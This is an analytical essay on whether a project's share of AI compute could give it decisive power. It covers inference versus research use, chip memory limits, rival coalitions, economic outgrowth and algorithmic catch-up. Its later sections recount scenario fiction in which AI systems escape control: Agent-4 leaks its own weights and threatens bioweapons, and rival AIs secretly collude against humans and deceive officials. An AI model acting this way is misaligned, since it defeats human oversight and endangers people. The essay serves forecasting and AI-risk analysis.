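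Running the AI researchers takes only 6% of compute because, in Dean's view, the company already has plenty of research labor by then. More copies would take chips away from experiments, so they would wait longer for results.

A simple version of the growth model gives thinking and experiments each a fixed weight in research, and the most productive split of compute is in proportion to those weights. Dean's split, with 6% of compute for thinking and 35% for experiments, would be the best one if thinking had a weight of 15% and experiments 85%. Thomas Kwa's range for the weight of labor, which here means thinking, is 12% to 35%, so it includes 15% but extends well above it.

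Doubling the AI researchers' compute from 6% to 12%, with the extra taken from experiments, would reduce research effort by about 5% if the researchers' compute has a weight of 15%, and increase it by about 13% if the weight is 35%. So 6% is reasonable if experiments matter as much as Dean thinks, and being somewhat wrong would lose little research effort.

Actual use in 2026 may be close to Dean's forecast of 4% of compute. If 2,000 people at OpenAI used an average of $3,000 of agent time a day, at customer prices, over 250 workdays, that would total $1.5 billion a year, or 3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. The headcount and the average are only illustrative. Customer prices also include a profit margin, so the true fraction of compute could be lower.

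The fraction may rise. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured use by the company's researchers, valued at the same customer prices. Three more doublings would take the illustrative 3% to 24% if total compute stayed the same. OpenAI would then have to take chips from experiments or customers, limit its researchers' use, or run cheaper models.

### More copies or faster ones

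A project with a fixed number of chips can run many slow copies of its AI or fewer fast ones. Dean works through this choice for an inference chip he expects the leading company to design for itself by 2027. Each would have the processing speed of 100 H100s and 200 times the H100's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read from its memory). The company's 6% would provide as much bandwidth as 4,000 of these chips in early 2027 and 10,000 at the end of the year.

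To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters. It also has to read a cache for each copy, which stores the results of processing that copy's earlier text. All the copies in a group can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs its own cache. The speed of each copy is therefore:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of parameters + number of copies × size of one cache)

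Dean assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, which fill 5 terabytes (TB) of the chip's 17.8 TB of memory. He sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches. If each copy works with about 20,000 tokens of text, its cache takes 25 gigabytes, so 440 copies fit. To add one token to every copy's text, the chip must read 16 TB. It reads 720 TB a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. At 440 copies per chip, 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies.

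For the fast arrangement, Dean spreads the model over 10 chips and runs only 10 copies on them. The group can read 7,200 TB a second and each step requires reading about 5.3 TB, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand chips make up 100 of these groups, which run 1,000 copies.

| 1,000 projected chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Time for one copy to write 1 million tokens |
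|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million | About 6 hours |
| Fastest copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million | About 12 minutes |

The fast arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by a factor of 15, because the chips read all 5 TB of parameters to serve only 10 copies. It could still be worthwhile for a chain of reasoning where each step depends on the one before, or for an attack that has to succeed before the victim notices. The slow copies would be better for running thousands of separate experiments.

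Customers already pay heavily for speed. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, Peter Steinberger's 100 coding agents cost about $1.3 million in a month. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that turning off the service's fast mode would have cut the bill to about $300,000.

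Dean's supplement gives three different figures for the size of the AI workforce. The last column of the table below multiplies the number of copies by their speed to get the equivalent number of human-speed thinkers. This calculation uses Dean's rate of 10 words a second for human thought and assumes that a token is about three quarters of a word.

| Place in the supplement | Copies | Speed of each | Human-speed equivalent |
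|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 times human speed | 50 million |
| Table, last quarter of 2027 | 600,000 | 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times | 19 million |
| Running text, average for 2027 | 300,000 | About 20 times | 6 million |

Dates explain some of the eightfold difference, since the workforce grows quickly during the year, but not all of it. The summary and the table both describe late 2027, and the table's four quarters average 450,000 copies rather than 300,000. The figure in the running text is close to the table's first quarter, when 300,000 copies write 230 tokens a second. The forecast isn't precise enough to support an argument that depends on whether OpenBrain has 20 million or 50 million human equivalents.

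Dean expects extra copies to become less useful as the models approach the limits of intelligence, so he thinks the company will favor faster copies in 2028. By then, two projects with equal compute could have very different workforces, depending on how each balances the number of copies against their speed.

### Why a share of H100e isn't a share of inference

H100e totals leave out memory, which often determines how many AI workers a chip can support. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip writes an answer, while arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it processes the user's input, all of which it can handle at once.

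Epoch AI's example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and reading them from memory once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens, with one reading per token, therefore takes at least 0.87 seconds, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds. With requests of 8,000 tokens, memory bandwidth is the limit until about 870 people are using the rack at once. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and extra users only slow everyone down.

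The length of each request matters even more. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens a second when responding to 8,000-token requests. With 128,000-token requests, they could generate about 500 million, a fortieth as many. AI researchers and programmers tend to use long inputs. Steinberger's agents, for example, used about 79,000 tokens per request.

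SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, notes that long conversations also strain the capacity of a chip's fast memory. Operators then have to move some caches to slower storage and bring them back when needed. A chip with more memory can hold more agents, even if it computes no faster.

Newer chips are also better suited to agents, which is why the world's agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while its processing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Li based the 4.6-fold estimate, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Using an earlier model, Epoch AI estimated in May that inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, so the result depends a good deal on the workload and method.

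A project's share of agent capacity therefore depends on the age of its chips. Suppose the world's chips provide 100 units of processing speed and 100 of agent capacity. If nobody retires any of them, Li's growth rates bring the totals to 260 and 460 a year later. The new chips add 160 units of speed and 360 of agent capacity, or 2.25 units of agent capacity per unit of speed. A project with 20% of the world's H100e would then have about 11% of the world's agent capacity if all its chips were old, and about 25% if they were all new.

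Differences between manufacturers' chips add to the uncertainty. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, while Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. The two companies' H100e totals are therefore not enough to tell which could run more copies of a given model.

### Trading training for inference

A developer can often match a stronger model's results by letting a weaker one think longer or make several attempts, which *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes can dramatically improve what a model can do. The developer can instead use more compute for training and then need less inference for each task. While at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil used this tradeoff to argue that developers should use roughly equal amounts of compute for training and for running models.

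The argument is easiest to see with a one-for-one trade, in which doubling training compute halves the inference needed for each task. Let *T* be training compute, *i* the inference per task and *N* the number of tasks. The developer wants to minimize the total:

total compute = *T* + *N* × *i*, with *T* × *i* held constant

Total compute is lowest when *T* = *N* × *i*, so half goes to training and half to inference. For example, a model that takes 100 units to train and 1 unit per task needs 500 units in total to complete 400 tasks. Doubling training to 200 units would cut inference to half a unit per task, or 200 units for all the tasks, and bring the total down to 400. Any further training would use more compute than it saved.

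OpenAI's even split in 2025 doesn't quite confirm the formula, because the R&D half includes experiments, which the formula leaves out. The trade between training and inference compute also has limits. A model that lacks the concepts a problem requires may never solve it, and repeated attempts help less when nobody can tell which one is right.

The best split depends on how much work the project wants done. With only 25 tasks instead of 400, the developer in the example should spend 50 units on training and 2 units on each task. A small project that wants a few very hard problems solved might therefore do well with a model that is trained with less compute but runs for a long time on each problem. A project that plans to run millions of AI workers should spend more on training, because better training improves every worker.

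Epoch AI researchers have called this last advantage "train once, deploy many". A project that doubles its compute can double both its training compute and its inference compute. If the extra training cuts the inference compute needed per task by 20%, the project can complete 2.5 times as many tasks. If it halves it, as in the one-for-one trade, the project can complete four times as many. A project with 20% of the world's compute could therefore do 2.5 to 4 times as much work as a project with 10%.

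This makes concentrated compute more powerful than the same compute divided among several developers who each have to train their own model. The advantage shrinks if a smaller project can get a model without training it, for example by downloading an open one.

The philosopher Toby Ord has considered what happens if AI progress comes increasingly from inference. If the first AI able to match human experts needs a lot of inference compute for each task, it will be too expensive for its developer to deploy millions of copies at once. That would slow the jump in labor that many takeover scenarios assume. Inference could also speed up training, because a developer can use a lot of inference compute to solve problems with one model, then train a successor to reach the same answers with less. The successor would be cheaper to run, and the developer could repeat the process.

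### After AI takes over the research

Until AI does most of the research, a project wins mainly by having the better model, and running more copies of a model that needs supervision helps only to a limited extent. Later, the copies could compete with a rival directly by looking for weaknesses in its computers, designing weapons, or running businesses, and the project could have far more copies working than its rival has people.

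*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that AI agents could easily log more hours than all American knowledge workers do today. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI estimates that this would be enough to run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open models. A project with a fifth of that capacity could run about 7 to 34 million agents on the best models.

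But the number of agents is a poor measure of labor. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. When Epoch AI instead divided the compute by an estimate of the human brain's processing speed, it got about 100,000 workers, roughly 500 times fewer.

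In a cyber contest, a project can use cheap inference to buy attacks almost directly. Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to study security patches that hadn't yet reached Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. At that price, $1 million of inference would pay for a thousand attacks of similar difficulty, if there were that many worthwhile targets. Speed would matter too, since an attack based on a patch works only on people who haven't installed the patch. A defender with more inference could search its own software for flaws first, but it would also have to get millions of users to update.

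Military contests would probably depend less on the number of AI copies a project can run, because new weapons also need factories. A project could use its AI workers to expand those factories, and an early lead in inference might then become a lead in weapons a few years later. But an opponent with an existing army could use that army in the meantime.

A project can also run much more inference by switching compute from its other uses. Dean's company runs 600,000 copies on 6% of its compute. If it stopped everything else and all its chips ran copies equally well, it could run 10 million, though the true number would be lower because the other chips are less suited to inference. A rival with a tenth of the company's compute and an equally efficient model could run a million copies by making the same switch, which is more than the company's 600,000. In the short run, the decision to stop research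 can therefore matter more than a tenfold difference in compute.

### The case against two phases

Reinforcement learning blurs the boundary between training and inference. The model attempts tasks as it trains, so Denain and Wu call the process inference-heavy. Generating synthetic data also requires running models. In Dean's split for late 2027, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, together with AI researchers, customers and monitoring, take up to 64% of the company's compute, though he classes only 19% as research automation and service to customers. A project with good inference hardware would therefore have an advantage in making its next model long before AI did most of its research.

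Model quality still matters afterward. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Running more copies wouldn't have changed that. A better model may also find a weakness that a worse one would miss on every attempt. Epoch AI finds that the best open models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. During an intelligence explosion, a project that moved all its chips from research to a contest could have the larger workforce for a few weeks, but then face a rival whose AI had become much better.

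The economic contest has also already begun, since companies are using customers' money to buy chips while people still direct the research. Inference therefore matters before the second phase, because serving customers is one of the main ways a company reaches that phase with a large share of compute.

Chips are also fairly easy to reassign. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. After OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run for security reasons in August 2026, the compute assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the compute Astra lost went to other models. This compute moved between models rather than from customers to research, but it shows how quickly a developer can find another use for its chips.

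Specialized hardware could make such moves harder. A project that bought mostly inference chips like the one in Dean's forecast could run more copies than expected from its H100e total, but it would pay for bandwidth that some training runs couldn't use.

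## Must a project outmatch all its rivals combined, or only the next largest?

A project probably has to outmatch the strongest group of rivals that would work together against it. That group could be a single company or most of the world, so the share of compute the project needs could vary widely. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, twice China's 10% but a quarter of the 80% that everyone else has combined. If the government merged OpenBrain's American rivals into it, the resulting project would have 50%, five times China's share and equal to everyone else's combined.

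| Leader | Compared with its largest single rival | Compared with China | Compared with everyone else combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain with 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times | 0.25 times |
| OpenBrain with 50% | 5 times | 5 times | Equal |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.1 times | About 0.6 times | About 0.15 times |

The largest rival in the first row has 16%, the share Dean forecasts for Google's AGI effort at the end of 2027. In the second row it is China, whose total includes chips that many separate companies buy or rent. In the third row it is Google DeepMind.

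If a leader has a fraction *s* of the world's compute, it has *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) times as much as everyone else combined. It needs 50% to equal them, 67% to have twice as much and 83% to have five times as much.

Suppose that, in the earlier growth model, λ is 0.5, algorithms are equal, and OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute. China then improves at 71% of OpenBrain's pace, but if everyone else pooled their 80%, they would improve twice as fast as OpenBrain. Whether OpenBrain is well ahead or far behind therefore depends on whether its rivals combine.

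### The case for counting only the next largest

Rivals who keep secrets from one another waste much of their compute on the same discoveries. Suppose eight projects have 10% each, the leader has 20%, and λ is again 0.5. Each of the eight improves at 71% of the leader's pace. Together they have four times the leader's compute, but that doesn't help any of them catch up. Each also has to use some of its compute for its own training runs.

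The American companies in *AI 2027* behave this way. OpenBrain's domestic competitors and other American owners have 50% of the world's compute, two and a half times what OpenBrain has. When the competitors fall behind in July 2027, they ask the government for regulations to slow OpenBrain down instead of pooling their chips. In the story's more hopeful ending, they combine with OpenBrain in return for a place in its leadership. A losing company may prefer to join the winning project rather than team up with others against it.

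Small owners of compute may not count as rivals. According to a video about the scenario by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, competing at the frontier takes about 10% of the world's most advanced chips. If that were a strict minimum, a leader with 20% could have at most eight serious competitors, and a leader with 50% at most five. But the figure is only a rough guide, since Meta's lab and SpaceXAI each had less than 10% at the end of 2025.

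After the merger in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has half of the world's compute. The other half seems less threatening than its size suggests, because only China's 10% belongs to a single project that could race against OpenBrain. Other countries have 20%. The last 20% is in the United States, but it sits in small clusters, runs critical applications, or would be too hard to gather and secure.

Even a fivefold compute advantage over the next largest project takes time to matter. In December 2027 of this ending, OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent have equally capable AI, because OpenBrain has spent its lead on making its systems safer. With λ at 0.5, five times the compute would put DeepCent only about five weeks behind after two months. The story has a similarly small gap by February, when OpenBrain's AI makes research 200 times faster and DeepCent's makes it 150 times faster. China considers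 going to war before the gap grows wider.

### The case for counting everyone

Rivals have the strongest reason to combine when another project is about to win. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on the *AI 2027* scenario in which two American companies, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. They fall further behind, and evidence leaks that OpenBrain's best AI, Agent-4, is working against the company. The two competitors then merge, and their teams work on a single AI. A month later the president transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to the merged company.

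If a leader is only slightly ahead of each competitor, a few of them could outmatch it by working together. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, the second and third largest American developers have 28% between them, while the leader has 20%. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 2.8 million H100e, while OpenAI used 1.7 million.

Compute outside the leading labs can also become dangerous quickly if a good model leaks. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 gets its own weights, the numbers that define the model, posted on public websites. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start running it. None of them could have trained such a model, but they already had the chips to run it.

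The American government tries to keep other countries out of this coalition by offering them 15% of its own AI compute if they accept inspections. If the United States has 70% of the world's compute, as in *AI 2027*, the offer amounts to 10.5% of the world total, slightly more than China's share. Preventing a coalition can therefore require the leader to give up a good part of its advantage.

Rivals' combined compute matters more once AI has taken over research and copies of AI models compete directly. Ten companies that each run a million copies of a model can do about as much factory planning or software repair as one company running ten million. They duplicate less work than ten research teams would, because there are many factories to plan and many programs to fix.

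Combining compute helps the rivals only if their models are nearly as good as the leader's. In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson estimated that a six-month gap during a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* amounts to a millionfold difference in effective compute. Having four times as many chips would make up very little of that difference. Combined compute therefore matters most when the projects have similarly capable models or when somebody has copied the leader's model.

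We don't know how readily governments and companies would form such alliances. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's story, Kokotajlo wrote that its upheavals seemed a bit too fast and its final treaty a bit too optimistic. But he took them seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also gain a decisive advantage by growing faster than everyone else until it produced nearly all the world's output, a possibility Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His argument is about economic output rather than compute, but it also depends on whether the other countries act together.

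When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares never change. If *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *g* is the common growth rate, its output after *t* years is:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ × e^(*gt*)

Every country's output grows by the same factor, so an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do most work. A country could then invest its output in making more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output to invest. (Revenue does something similar for an AI company that spends it on chips.) In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. With *k* as a constant, the growth rate is *kY*, and output follows a hyperbola:

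*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Larger economies now grow faster, so their shares rise. As in the accelerating model of research, output becomes infinite at a finite time, here when *t* reaches 1 ÷ (*kY*₀).

Whether a minority share can grow into a majority depends on how closely the rivals cooperate. Suppose the leader starts with 40% of world output, and each economy initially grows 1% a year for every 10% of world output it produces. The leader then starts out growing at 4%. Two separate rivals with 30% each grow at 3%, but if they trade freely and act as one economy, they grow at 6%.

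| Years | Leader's share if all grow at one steady rate | Leader's share against two separate rivals | Leader's share against the same rivals as one bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 44% | 31% |
| 16 | 40% | 49% | 7% |
| 24 | 40% | 82% | Close to 0% |

The leader passes 50% of world output in the seventeenth year if its rivals stay apart, but if they trade as a bloc, the leader is almost irrelevant by then. Davidson therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about 25%, so the rest of the world could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it.

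The lead can also be measured in years. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3%, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. Davidson supposes that both then follow the same accelerating path, 14 years apart. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. It has over 99% of their combined output, although it is still 14 years ahead.

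A country could pass 50% of world output if it gained from AI before the others did. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would rise from 25% to 73%. The same relative growth would bring China's share to two thirds. The comparison is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far short of a majority.

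A group of countries might reach a majority sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have 50.5% of world output. Without Australia, their share would fall below half.

Trade matters so much because a country's bargaining power depends on how it would fare alone. A country with a 25% share can't demand a deal that gives it a majority, since it would shrink toward irrelevance without trade. A country with 60% could cut off the others and still outgrow them. Breaking up supply chains might temporarily cut everyone's output by two thirds, but the 60% country would keep its share, and it could recover quickly if economies were doubling every few weeks.

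A majority coalition might not stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. He thinks that a shared ideology could hold a group of countries together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

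### A majority of compute isn't a majority of output

In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70% of the world's compute, more than twice as much as everyone else combined. But the real United States produces only a quarter of world output, a third as much as the rest of the world. A project with half the world's compute could therefore fall well short of what Davidson's argument requires, because most factories, machines and raw materials are in other countries.

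A single company would have to grow even more. Davidson imagines one that gets a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's compute. It would then have to build more physical capital than the $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before competitors caught up, its capital would have to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. But he had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI matched humans.

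He later decided that the company would have more time and better technology than he had assumed. In the most plausible version he could imagine, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month at first. Six monthly doublings would bring it to only $16 trillion, so the doublings would have to get much faster. He would still bet against this scenario.

The whole argument also requires growth to accelerate. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the shares would stay roughly the same.

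### How quickly could rivals copy the leader?

Davidson's greatest doubt is about technology spreading from the leader to its rivals. Followers can reverse-engineer the leader's robots or train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad. German companies, for example, might use American AI to build advanced robots in German factories, and by then it would be very hard to keep the designs in the United States. He therefore thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the spread.

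Kokotajlo disagreed with him in the forum discussion, partly because copying might not speed up along with research. If AI made progress 100 times faster in the leading country, its products would be obsolete before engineers elsewhere had worked out how to make them. Leaks would also become rarer as AI replaced the people who now know the secrets.

Davidson replied that other countries would have AI too, and that it would speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally capable AI, so the disagreement is mostly about whether other countries would have it. They probably would if the leader sold its best systems or several companies had similar ones, but if one company kept its best AI to itself, a follower would have to use AI that was months older.

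Kokotajlo thought that even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. His example was Israel with 5% of the world's compute, against an America with more than ten times as much. He withdrew the example almost at once because he thought America would catch up quickly with that much compute. So although he expects leads to be powerful, he thought a single rival with enough extra compute could overcome one. In the growth model, ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast if λ is 0.5.

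A rival coalition could include companies that have hardly any AI compute. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Davidson argues that ASML could demand a large share of a leading AI project's profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI could get around ASML by buying the company, hiring away its staff or outbidding it for parts. Davidson expects that to take many months, which could be as long as the project's lead.

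### Bargains between AI systems

The strongest AI systems might combine more easily than governments or companies. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running huge numbers of copies of its one to three best AIs, so that about ten "minds" would make almost every important decision. Ten negotiators could reach a deal much faster than the world's governments, especially if they thought hundreds of times faster than people.

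Both endings of *AI 2027* include such a deal. In the darker one, OpenBrain's Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 want different things but agree in 2028 to support each other against humans. The next year they persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs, though officials think it will serve both countries. Agent-5 is far more capable and has more compute, yet it prefers a compromise to a fight it might lose.

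In the other ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to the people in charge of it, while DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to their power. Safer-4 gets most of them, and DeepCent-2 accepts a few percent more in return for letting the Americans replace China's government. The summary of *AI 2027* attributes the favorable terms to the Chinese AI's lower ability and smaller supply of compute. A fivefold advantage in compute thus gets the Americans a better deal, but the weaker side still receives a share of the resources.

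Compute doesn't always predict the terms of a deal so well. In the AI Futures Project's variation, America has far more compute than the rest of the world combined. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, would probably lose a war against America and its AI, Elara-3. Yet they negotiate a deal that gives Deep-2 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and America and its allies the remaining 25%.

Each side should accept any deal that it prefers to fighting:

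smallest acceptable share = chance of winning a war × value of winning it

Shortly before the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10%. If they cared only about their expected share of resources, they should have accepted any share above 10%. If Elara-3's side had a 90% chance of winning, it should have accepted 25% only if victory in war was worth at most 28% as much as having everything peacefully. That is possible, because the war might kill a large part of humanity, and a quarter of the universe might satisfy people almost as well as all of it.

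Compute share is therefore only a partial measure of bargaining power. It affects who would win a fight, but the deal also depends on how much each side fears fighting. Agent-4 can threaten to release biological weapons, while Elara-3 has to protect people, obey the law and ask permission. Elara-3 has advantages too, since humans support it and it can tell the truth about its intentions.

A bargain also has to hold when the stronger side could break it. *AI 2027* solves this by having both countries gradually switch to chips that run only Consensus-1, which enforces the treaty. A country that broke the treaty halfway through the switch would have to fight the converted part of its own data centers as well as the other country's.

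Counting chips shows how far the change has to go. Suppose America has 50 units of compute, China has 10, and both have converted 30%. If America broke the treaty, it would have 35 units against 25, made up of its own 15 converted units and China's 10. It would still have the advantage. The two sides become equal when:

America's unconverted compute = America's converted compute + China's compute

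With these numbers, that happens at 40%. If America had only 20 units, it would happen at 25%. A larger advantage makes it harder for the weaker side to trust a deal in its early stages, though the countries could reduce the risk by replacing their most important chips first.

### Why many powers might survive

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that either way of counting rivals would identify a winner. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, he wrote to Davidson, but America can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a state needed a large economy to defend itself, but a country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack no longer does, so outgrowing it may bring very little power over it.

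If he is right, a project could have 90% of the world's compute and still face several governments it couldn't command. It might control trade and technology, but that falls short of the complete world domination Bostrom describes.

Davidson granted that his essay should have dealt with this. He replied that an enormous economic lead would bring an enormous technological one, which would probably let the leader eventually destroy or block its opponents' nuclear weapons. The time between economic and military dominance therefore matters, because until the leader had such technology, even a poor nuclear-armed country with few AI chips could refuse its demands.

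## Can better or stolen algorithms make up for a small share?

Better algorithms can make up for a small share of compute, but usually only for months. A project that steals a rival's model can catch up, but it will fall behind again if it has fewer chips. In 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models between a few months and a year behind the best American ones, even though some Chinese developers had less than a tenth of the leaders' compute.

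### What a fourfold edge is worth

Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a project has 10% of the world's compute and its algorithms are four times as efficient as those of a rival with 40%, the two have equal effective compute:

10% × 4 = 40% × 1

If both projects use the same fraction of their compute for training, they can train equally capable models. But the larger project will then pull ahead, because the smaller one has already used the ideas that made its algorithms four times better, and its next improvement is harder to find. If both exponents in the earlier growth model are 0.5, the larger project's algorithms improve twice as fast as the smaller one's. Even if nothing leaks, the smaller project's algorithmic lead disappears in two and a half years if the larger project's algorithms improve threefold a year, or in 14 months if they improve tenfold.

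How much a better algorithm helps can also depend on how much compute a project has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To reach the same result, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A small project that invented an algorithm like this would gain less from it than a large rival that copied it.

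### How fast algorithms improve

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a rival can overcome a given edge. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, found three estimates that roughly agree. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracked the prices of open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and estimated that efficiency improves about threefold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in 2025.

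Epoch AI's best guess is higher, at tenfold a year, because Epoch tries to include the later stages of training that most estimates leave out. Its 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the compute needed to match an existing model falls even faster, by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

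| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time to make up a fourfold edge |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 15 months |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 12 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 7 months (4 to 24) |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 4 to 6 months |

A reader of the LessWrong version of MIRI's post objected that most of the result came from a few wasteful models. The reader argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used huge amounts of compute to make up for mediocre algorithms, so later models could easily match them with far less. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure the best algorithms. But a follower usually wants to match a particular model, and can do so with much less compute if the leader was wasteful.

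None of these figures measures how far one developer's algorithms are ahead of another's. Many of the statistical estimates assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the results, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of the estimates.

Comparing individual models gives a rough idea of how much companies' algorithms differ. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train and scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, took about an eighth as much compute and scores 150. The training figures are speculative, but a fourfold edge between two leading American companies is clearly possible. Such an edge may not last. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released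 Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 and took about a ninetieth of Grok 4's training compute.

### How far the followers trail

The table below gives several recent estimates of the lag. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, made one of them when it evaluated a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Followers | Period | Lag behind the frontier | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
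| Open-weight models | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, include many Chinese models among the best. They trail the frontier by four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a follower improving at that rate would need about seven months to reach its current level. The measured lag is only four months because the frontier moves in jumps. Closed models had first passed the open models' level four months earlier, but were already 8 points above it.

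In July 2026 Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3 doesn't settle whether he was right, because CAISI's preliminary estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and so has a wide margin of error.

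Other sources measure the gap in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of about 3%. These figures are hard to convert into months. If the leading models already get nearly every question right, a follower can be within 3% of them and still be far behind on harder work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost completely closed, but also that AI is becoming too capable for the benchmarks.

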